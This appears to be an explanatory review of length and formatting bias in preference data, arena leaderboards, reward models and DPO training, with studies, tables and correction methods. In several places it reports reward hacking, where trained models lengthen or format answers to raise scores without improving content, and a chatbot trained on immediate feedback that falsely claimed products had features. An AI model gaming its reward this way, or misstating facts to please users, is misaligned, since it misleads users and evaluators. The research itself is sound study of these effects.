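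The average also depends on the occasions it covers. An annotator who is paid to read both answers side by side may choose the long one 75% of the time, while the same person might choose it 40% of the time when reading on a phone in a hurry. Both averages are real, but a developer who collects only the first will train a model for annotators' reading conditions instead of users'.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this adds 5–10% to the cost. To detect constructed preferences, researchers also need reworded versions of the same item. When studying length preferences, they could also vary the imagined reader or the time available and check whether the choice changes for a sensible reason.

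### Liking an answer and being served by it

A choice can express a real, stable preference and still favour an answer that serves the person badly. Annotators usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a shopping-advice chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, such as learning that the television did not have the required resolution. A language model supplied the feedback in both cases.

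The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
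| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. In the researchers' examples, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that products had features they lacked. Participants could not check this before buying.

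Liang and colleagues studied false claims in an artificial shopping task and did not vary length. But length can also make an answer seem better at first than it turns out to be in use. Someone may prefer the long answer about boiling eggs but then struggle to find the cooking time in it, or prefer the short one and undercook an egg because it doesn't mention high altitude. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to ask people again after they have used the answer.

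## How much length sways people's choices

When two answers on SEAL Showdown differ greatly in length, the longer one usually wins. In September 2025, Scale AI reported that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

These figures add up to 87% because users can also call a tie. If the side an answer appears on makes no difference, the remaining 13% of such pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the longer answer a win rate of 73.5%.

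The gap between 20% and 67% is a length effect, meaning an association between an answer's length and its chance of winning, whatever the cause. Length bias is the part of that effect caused by length itself rather than better content. Raw win rates can't isolate length bias because different models wrote the two answers, and the wordier model may also have been more accurate. A very short answer can also be a refusal or leave out much of what the user asked for. Gaps of 2,000 tokens arise mostly on requests that can take a long answer, such as a report or a program, so the 67% doesn't apply to requests that need only a short one, such as an egg recipe.

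In a smaller study, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models each trained a chat assistant from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online compared the assistants' answers. The longer answer won 72% of 999 votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. No length-ratio group had more than 220 votes, so the 57% may not differ from an even split. The rise could come from length bias or from missing content, since an answer one-seventh as long as the other has probably left something out.

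### Style control

Researchers can estimate how models would compare if their answers had the same length and layout by adding those features to the Bradley–Terry regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, on Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS ran at the time. The ordinary ranking predicts votes from the difference between two models' scores, βA − βB. Style control adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers:

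P(A chosen over B) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, list items and bold passages. The regression estimates the γ coefficients and the model scores from the same votes. Setting every z to zero then gives a prediction for two answers of equal length and layout.

Suppose model A usually writes 300 words and model B 200, and A wins 62% of their comparisons. If A wins 62% whether its answer is 50 words longer or 150, the estimate of γ for length stays near zero and A keeps its whole advantage. If A wins more often when its answer is longer by more, γ is positive, and the regression moves part of A's advantage from its score to the length term. A win rate of 62% corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. If A's usual extra length accounts for 0.24 of that, style control leaves 0.26, and A's predicted win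 rate at equal length is 56%. The regression can separate the two effects only if the difference in length varies between comparisons. If A's answers were always 100 words longer, the regression could not separate A's quality from its length using only the votes between these two models.

LMSYS measures the difference in length relative to the combined length:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

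Dividing the difference in length by the total length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but few readers would notice that in the longer pair, while in the shorter pair one answer is twice as long as the other. Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, which treats the two pairs alike.

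The regression then standardises this relative difference, so that one unit of z is one standard deviation across all the comparisons. A coefficient of 0.249 is therefore the effect of one standard deviation, not of one token or a doubling in length. Huang and colleagues, who copied the method, describe this step explicitly.

The length coefficient was 0.249 in August 2024, which means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning (exp(0.249) = 1.28). Between two otherwise equal models, this raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. LMSYS did not publish the standard deviation. If it were 0.3, the 61-word egg answer would have about a 61% chance against the 19-word one on length alone, and an answer of 520 tokens would have a 50.4% chance against one of 500.

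The coefficients for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length.

The rankings changed noticeably. These are some of the overall positions from August 2024, where models could share a rank:

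| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many users doubted that ranking, and LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well. Claude 3 Opus rose far more under the formatting control than under the length control, even though length had the larger coefficient. A model's change in rank depends on both the coefficient and how unusual its answers are, and Claude 3 Opus's answers probably had little formatting relative to their length.

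On Showdown, controlling for length alone dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform.

### Estimates since 2024

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression for Chatbot Arena. They used a language model to classify the tone of each reply, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but length still had the largest of the ten coefficients, 0.2381. Chen and colleagues built on the 2024 method but didn't restate how they scaled the features. If the scaling was the same, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 27%.

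Style control has been the default view of the Arena leaderboard since May 2025. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, released the code for it in *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can estimate the coefficients from the votes it publishes. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues used the same method to make their own estimates in two rounds of voting.

| Votes | Length coefficient | Increase in odds | Chance against an equal model |
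|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.249 | 28% | 56% |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 27% | 56% |
| RSI Arena, first round | 0.169 | 18% | 54% |
| RSI Arena, second round | 0.394 | 48% | 60% |

The two estimates from Chatbot Arena are practically the same, although the later one comes from a regression with more features. The RSI Arena estimates are much less certain because they are based on about 800 and 1,100 votes. Their 95% intervals are −0.04 to 0.37 for the first round and 0.24 to 0.56 for the second, so the difference between the rounds could be chance. The standard deviation also differs between sets of votes, and some of the assistants in RSI Arena gave unusually short answers. Nothing in the table suggests that the effect has reversed, but it isn't enough to tell whether the effect has grown or shrunk among leading models.

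A much larger set of recent votes comes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fitted a regression to 127,092 French-language votes on 116 models. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning. This figure is on a different scale from the 27% for Chatbot Arena, because the researchers standardised the raw difference in tokens rather than the relative difference. They also included measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, which overlap with length and lowered the estimate for it. When they kept only votes between randomly paired models, the figure was 5.0%.

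The effect in the French data was concentrated in short answers. Among shorter answers, a standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among answers longer than the median. This fits LMSYS's reason for using relative differences, since 100 more tokens can double a short answer but add little to one of 1,500 tokens. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that short answers are more often incomplete, so extra words add something the user needs.

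### Length control for an automated judge

Automated judges also favour long answers, and researchers corrected for this before LMSYS did. AlpacaEval also serves as a ranking of chat models, in which the judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Their regression is

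P(model chosen over baseline) = σ(model term + φ tanh(ΔL/s) + instruction term)

ΔL is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Its value is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The researchers fit a separate φ for each model, whereas Arena uses one length coefficient for all models. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the 805 instructions.

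One experiment tested how easily a developer could raise a model's score with longer answers. Models were told either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Preview was the baseline, so its ordinary answers scored 50% by definition. Its concise answers scored 22.9% and its detailed ones 64.3%. After the correction for length, they scored 41.9% and 51.6%.

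The corrected ranking was also closer to people's votes. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the evidence for an improvement was only moderate (p = 0.07). This was in early 2024, before Arena had style control, so the human ranking still reflected any preference people had for long answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than people did, or that developers had exploited the judge's preference. It doesn't show that people had no preference for length, or that their preference was a mistake.

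The correction did not fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled score of a model based on Llama 3 still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length the researchers requested.

### Nuisance, detail or taste

Researchers can agree on the length coefficient and still disagree about whether to remove it, because they have three different accounts of how length is connected to a choice. In the diagrams below, an arrow means that one thing affects another.

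| Account | Diagram | What style control takes out |
|---|---|---|
| Length is a nuisance | model → quality → choice; model → length → choice | An influence unrelated to quality |
| Length carries detail | model → length → detail → choice | Part of the answer's quality |
| People like fuller answers | model → length → choice ← taste for fuller answers | Something people want |

LMSYS describes length as a confounder. Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things, such as hot weather, which increases both ice-cream sales and drownings. Length is a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, because the model determines the length of its answers and that length may then affect people's choices. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator. Both groups correct for it in the same way, by holding length equal.

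The case for removing the effect of length from a ranking is strongest when people use the ranking to judge ability. A developer can make a model wordier with a one-sentence instruction, but this doesn't make the model any better at mathematics or less likely to invent facts. Such an instruction raised GPT-4 Preview's AlpacaEval score by 14 points. On Showdown, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with deeper thinking. Hardly anyone wants to wait, so users seem to have mistaken the delay for a sign of quality, and people may mistake length for quality in the same way.

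On the second account, length matters because longer answers have room for more facts. Detail could also cause length, since a model with more to explain needs more words. Style control is flawed either way, because it has no term for detail and so attributes some of detail's effect to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem in 2024, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

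Dubois and colleagues tried to cheat their own benchmark by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw score was 3.7%, but the length-controlled score was 25.9%. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The cut answers had actually lost because they had almost no content left. The researchers then added a penalty that limits how much the regression attributes losses to length, which reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%.

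In RSI Arena, assistants with longer typical answers had higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was still 0.72 after style control, so either the assistants that wrote more were also better in other ways, or the control removed too little. One assistant's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens between the two rounds. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a common reference model to 35 below, which suggests that its longer answers also had better content.

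Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether controlling for length and formatting brings the Compar:IA ranking closer to measures of ability that don't use people's votes, as it should if length and formatting were only a nuisance. They compared the ranking of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 with formatting controlled, and 0.64 with formatting, length and language controlled. The full control also lowered the correlation with five of six narrower benchmarks.

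This counts against treating the controlled ranking as a purer measure of ability, but it is weak evidence about length. The full control also removes the effects of vocabulary and sentence structure, and some of the narrower benchmarks covered only ten models. Benchmarks also measure different things from everyday questions, so a model can be excellent at competition mathematics and still explain a mortgage badly.

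On the third account, length itself affects people's choices, but this is not an error. Someone might read both answers about eggs, see that they contain the same three facts, and still prefer the longer one because the short one seems curt. Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA rank models by what people prefer, so a ranking that ignored this taste would not fully measure preference. A developer who removed the taste from the training data would give these users answers they like less.

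This argument has limits. Voters on a comparison site choose between two answers once, and they might tire of long answers if they had to read them every day. Even if most voters prefer long answers, that is no reason to send long answers to the rest. These objections are about whose taste counts and when, and they would apply equally to a taste for humour.

In both the nuisance and taste accounts, length affects people's choices. The accounts differ over whether that influence should count, which can't be settled by regression. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side so that readers can use the one that suits their purpose. The two rankings differ greatly for some models. Under the full control, GPT-5.3 rises 43 places on Compar:IA and gpt-oss-120b falls 48.

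### Changing length with the content fixed

All the arena estimates come from answers as the models wrote them. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that holds content fixed can separate bias from quality.

For such an experiment, an editor would write some pairs with the same facts in different numbers of words, and others with different numbers of facts in the same number of words. Annotators would compare the answers with the sides assigned at random and a tie option. With answers about boiling eggs, the two accounts predict:

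| Pair | If only length matters | If only detail matters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 facts in 19 words against the same 3 in 61 words | The longer answer wins | An even split, or the shorter answer wins |
| 3 facts in 61 words against 8 facts in 61 words | An even split | The answer with 8 facts wins |

Length and the number of facts could both matter, and the experiment would then show how much each contributes. Suppose the longer wording won 55% of the first kind of pair and the answer with more facts won 65% of the second. These win rates correspond to Bradley–Terry score advantages of 0.20 and 0.62. If the advantages add up, the 61-word answer with eight facts would beat the 19-word answer with three about 69% of the time, and length itself would account for about a quarter of its advantage.

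On Chatbot Arena, one standard deviation of length moved the win rate from 50% to 56%. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result for an effect of that size, a study needs about 540 independent comparisons. It needs more if some votes are ties or if the same people and prompts recur.

Existing tests with human judges give conflicting results and don't isolate the effect of length, because the content changed along with it. People usually preferred Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries even when the edit made them shorter, but the editors were also fixing faults. In Hu, Song and colleagues' check, professionals mostly rejected brief answers, which had probably lost useful material.

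If annotators preferred the longer of two answers with the same facts, extra detail couldn't be the reason. The preference could still be either a taste for length or a nuisance, where annotators take length as a sign of content. To find out which, a researcher could tell half of the annotators that both answers contain exactly the same facts. If their preference for the longer answer disappeared, they had probably been taking length as a sign of content. If it remained, it would look more like a taste, especially if the same people still preferred the longer answer after using it.

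The results would also need to be broken down by type of request. *Search Arena* (2025), which compares models that search the web, estimates a separate length coefficient for each type of question. Someone who asks for the date of a battle probably wants a shorter answer than someone who asks about its causes. The average effect of length could be close to zero even if both had strong but opposite preferences.

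## How training turns a preference for length into longer answers

If people choose the longer of two answers 56% of the time, a model that copied their choices in proportion would write the longer kind of answer slightly more than half the time. Preference fine-tuning instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, so a small advantage for longer ones can change almost everything the model writes.

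Preference data often favours longer answers only slightly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen answers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. But a reward model can learn to favour length easily, because the answers in almost every pair visibly differ in length, while correctness may depend on a single word and on knowledge the model lacks. The chat model is then trained to raise the reward model's score, which it can do more easily by adding words than by becoming more accurate.

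### From 56% to nearly every answer

Suppose a chat model's answers to a prompt average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 80, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with length. If scores and lengths are jointly normal, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will, on average, score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected length is about 0.7 standard deviations (0.4 × 1.77) above the mean, or about 257 words, even if the extra words don't improve the answer.

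| Answers sampled | Average length of the pick, correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words | 200 words |
| 4 | 233 words | 259 words |
| 16 | 257 words | 302 words |
| 64 | 275 words | 335 words |

The correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how much people care about length. If a reward model had learned only that longer answers win 51% of the time, its scores would depend only on length, and best-of-16 would pick the longest answer every time.

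In reinforcement learning, the size of the score differences matters too. Suppose each standard deviation of length adds 0.24 to the score, which corresponds to a 56% preference for an answer one standard deviation longer. If lengths are normally distributed, the exp(r/β) weighting in the penalised objective's solution raises the average length by 0.24/β standard deviations and leaves the spread unchanged. At β = 0.1, the average rises by 2.4 standard deviations, which is from 200 words to 392 if the standard deviation is 80 words. About 99% of the new answers are longer than the old average. This calculation assumes that each extra word adds the same amount to the score at any length, and a real training run may stop before it reaches the optimum.

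### How much of the gain was length

The most detailed early measurements come from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions as its labels, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both answers, following instructions that made one of them worse.

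| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, the rise within bands made up only 2% of the total gain. That figure is rough because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths, and a run with a stronger KL penalty gave 15%. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more. This method also counts gains from any useful detail that came with extra length as gains from length, so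 the other 98% on WebGPT isn't necessarily padding.

The reward models followed length much more closely than the data seem to justify. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models ranked each training pair. For most pairs, the two scores were almost equal. Where the models were confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice. They seem to have learned little from the difficult pairs and to have picked up a rule about length from the easy ones. Imbalanced data can't fully explain this, because the correlation between reward and length on RLCD was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the pairs by length.

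They then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest at a target length L, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained model's answers with those from the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT win rate | Stack win rate | RLCD win rate |
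|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 answers, no further training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, training with the learned reward models did little better than training to maximise length alone. The simulated annotators may have favoured long answers, but that can't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, yet it won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. It discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, as repetition would, so the model may have lengthened its answers with more descriptive text instead. Without the penalty, answers from length-only training on RLCD won just 51% of comparisons.

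*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The model's scores for 4,000 answers rose clearly with the logarithm of their length, though chosen answers in that dataset are only about 5% longer than rejected ones. The 4,000 answers presumably came from many prompts, and a reward model's scores aren't strictly comparable between prompts. Singhal and colleagues' correlations are firmer evidence because they compare eight answers to the same prompt.

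### Newer reward models

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way for a model to raise its score without improving. But the direction of the length bias is no longer predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length (both averaged under 200 words) and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the padded correct answer to the incorrect one as often as it prefers the unpadded correct answer.

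All five reward models showed a significant length bias. The oldest could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of normal length, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded, so its scores evidently depended on length. Several of the newer models favored shorter answers and could score a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Training a chat model with such a reward model could make its answers too short. The test covers only mathematics, where padding adds little, so the same reward models may behave differently on requests for advice.

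Reinforcement learning doesn't have to lengthen answers. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a reward based on how accurately a model can reconstruct the instruction from the answer alone. Extra words raise this reward only if they are on topic. Training on it improved benchmark results, and the researchers saw no corresponding growth in answer length.

Training can also lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to human preferences. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, cites a finding that a bias in the objective of GRPO makes answers longer, especially incorrect ones. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use on problems with checkable answers. If a recent model writes too much, preference data may therefore not be the cause.

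### Why DPO also lengthens answers

In DPO, an answer's score is β log(p/q). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this score is a sum:

r(answer) = β × [ log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(pₙ/qₙ) ]

with one term for each of the n tokens. Suppose that β is 0.1 and training makes every token 1% more likely. The score of a 50-token answer rises by 0.05 and that of a 400-token answer by 0.40. Training can therefore raise the score of a long chosen answer with much smaller changes per token. As *Limite 1B* (2026) explains, the gap in score between two answers of different lengths then partly reflects length. That model's developers used the average per token instead. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) summarises earlier work that makes a related point, that longer answers receive more gradient updates than concise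 ones.

The sum doesn't always favour length, since a long rejected answer also has more tokens whose probabilities training lowers. The two effects might roughly cancel if chosen and rejected answers had the same average length, but they probably don't when chosen answers tend to be longer.

Park and colleagues were the first to measure the result. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries, where chosen texts average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. On both datasets, the model's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything annotators had compared. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) made the answers even longer.

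Park and colleagues attribute this to behaviour outside the training data. On the answers in the dataset, the DPO score had little or no correlation with length. On the model's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the score (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. When a model writes an answer, it tends to pick tokens that training has made more likely, so log(p/q) is positive on average at each step and the sum grows with length. This would happen even if the model had learned nothing about length. The doubling in length is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the score.

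### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting can spread in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting patterns in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. For each pattern, they also made 200 pairs, each matching an answer that contained the pattern with a copy that had only the pattern removed. GPT-4 and several reward models then judged the pairs. If a pattern doesn't affect a model's judgments, the answer that has it should win about half the time.

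| Pattern | In answers people chose | In answers people rejected | Win rate with GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate with FsfairX, a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 75.8% | 68.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 80.5% | 28.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 88.8% | 59.5% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 87.3% | 64.5% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 86.8% | 15.0% |

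People chose answers with bold type and lists more often, but those answers may also have been longer or come from better models. The evidence for GPT-4's preferences is much clearer because the two answers in each pair had the same content. No people judged these edited pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much people like bold type itself.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how little data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They started with at most 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every pair that contained the pattern. The resulting reward model barely favored lists, which won 51% of the edited pairs. Next, they added pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Lists won 71.5% when these additions made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs) and 77.5% when they made up 0.7% (about 500 pairs). For bold type,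 adding the same 0.7% raised the win rate from 57.5% to 88%.

So few pairs were probably enough because nothing else in the data contradicted them. The researchers had removed every other example of the pattern. The two answers in each pair differed only in that pattern, so the reward model could lower its loss on these pairs only by scoring the pattern higher. In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose, so a few hundred pairs favoring lists would probably have less effect.

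Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train a chat model. The reward models scored five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt for DPO. The chat model already used bold type and lists often, and training made it use them more. The researchers expect a larger effect when a developer repeats the scoring and training on the model's latest answers, because changing the format raises the reward more easily than improving the content does.

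### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, second on the leaderboard. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model it released for download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that this version was labelled as optimised for conversation, and that Chatbot Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

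In a response that the blogger Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons for public review, added the public, downloadable version to the site and changed its policies. In those comparisons, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the public one, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the news site AiNews.

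Length and formatting explain only part of that gap. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control. That is still well above the older models that beat the public version. The experimental version also dropped when Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as style. The two versions may also have differed in content. None of these statements describes how Meta tuned the experimental version, so it is unclear whether Meta aimed for longer answers or got them as a by-product of training on people's choices. Either way, voters liked the result, at least when they saw it once beside another answer.

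### Learning a preference or overshooting it

If people prefer 200-word answers to 100-word ones, a model that moves from 100 words to 200 has learned what they want, but one that goes on to 800 may have overshot. A reward model often can't learn from the data at what length answers become too long.

Suppose a dataset contains only answers of 100 and 200 words, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The longer answer should then score 0.41 higher. A reward model could fit this equally well by adding 0.41 for every 100 words or for every doubling in length. The first rule predicts that 92% of people would choose 800 words over 200, and the second predicts 69%. The true figure might be 20%, but no comparison in the data includes an 800-word answer, so neither rule would lose accuracy on a similar test set. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the general problem as a gap between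 measurement and optimisation. Researchers measure a bias on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the model towards answers that may be quite different.

Park and colleagues' dialogue model seems to have learned to write longer answers than it needed to. Within the first tenth of one pass through the data, its answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate with GPT-4 as judge peaked. With further training, the answers kept getting longer but didn't win more often. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so people might have stopped preferring the longer ones sooner. A version trained with a length penalty ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long, so even with GPT-4 as judge, much of the extra length was unnecessary.

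To check for overshooting, a developer could take questions that the trained model answers in 400 words, prepare good answers of 100, 200 and 800 words, and ask people to compare them. If people prefer 400 words to 200, the model has learned a real preference, at least for those questions, but if they prefer 200, it has overshot. The developer could also check by collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers, but only if some of those answers are still short.

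## Ways to correct for length

A developer can correct for length in the comparisons, in the reward model or during optimisation. These corrections all change the default length of the chat model's answers. A developer can also train the chat model to follow instructions about length, so that the user can choose how long answers are.

### Balancing the comparisons

The simplest correction is to change the data so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the counts for 3,200 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the other 223 the lengths differed by fewer than ten words. To balance the data, a developer could drop 811 of the pairs in which the longer answer won, about a quarter of the 3,200, or count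 each pair in which the shorter answer won 1.75 times.

Dropping pairs until longer answers win and lose equally often would discard some pairs where the longer answer won because it contained something useful. Even after this balancing, a reward model can still learn that much longer answers win if the longer answer has 200 extra words when it wins but only 20 when it loses.

Singhal and colleagues found that balancing barely weakened the link between reward and length in their conversation data. They also tried dropping pairs according to the reward model's confidence, and adding pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different prompt. According to *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), each of these changes either made the reward model less accurate or left a sizeable correlation with length.

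### A separate score for length

The *ODIN* method gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L. Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( (QA + LA) − (QB + LB) )

The training loss includes another term that separates the two scores:

|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when L is perfectly correlated with the number of tokens and Q is uncorrelated with it. A third term discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards L and trains the chat model on Q alone.

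Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained such a reward model on about 22,000 OpenAssistant comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the corrected model still favored longer answers more than annotators did. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The published accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model scored it higher in about 78% and the corrected one in about 73%. When annotators had chosen the shorter answer, the ordinary model scored that answer higher 39.3% of the time and the corrected one 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. The correlation presumably covers answers to many prompts at once, so it can be close to zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

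The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original. Because GPT-4 favours long answers, they compared the best result each method reached at a given average length. From 210 tokens upward, *ODIN* did better than ordinary reward models, even when those were combined with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight students who compared answers at three matched lengths also preferred it. The developer has to retrain the reward model, but the second output adds almost no computation and the reinforcement learning stage needs no new settings.

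### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Post-hoc calibration corrects the scores of an existing reward model. Huang and colleagues, who introduced it, estimate the average score of answers at each length and subtract it:

corrected score = score − average score at that length

Suppose a long answer scores 2.1 and a short one 1.7.

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.1 | 1.7 |
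| Average score at that length | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Corrected score | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The original scores predict that 60% of people would choose the long answer, but the corrected scores predict that 55% would choose the short answer, because its score is further above the usual score for its length.

The average may include too few answers if the band of lengths is narrow, or answers that differ too much in length if it is wide. Huang and colleagues therefore fit a straight line around each length, giving more weight to answers of nearly the same length and less to outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers were enough for a useful estimate.

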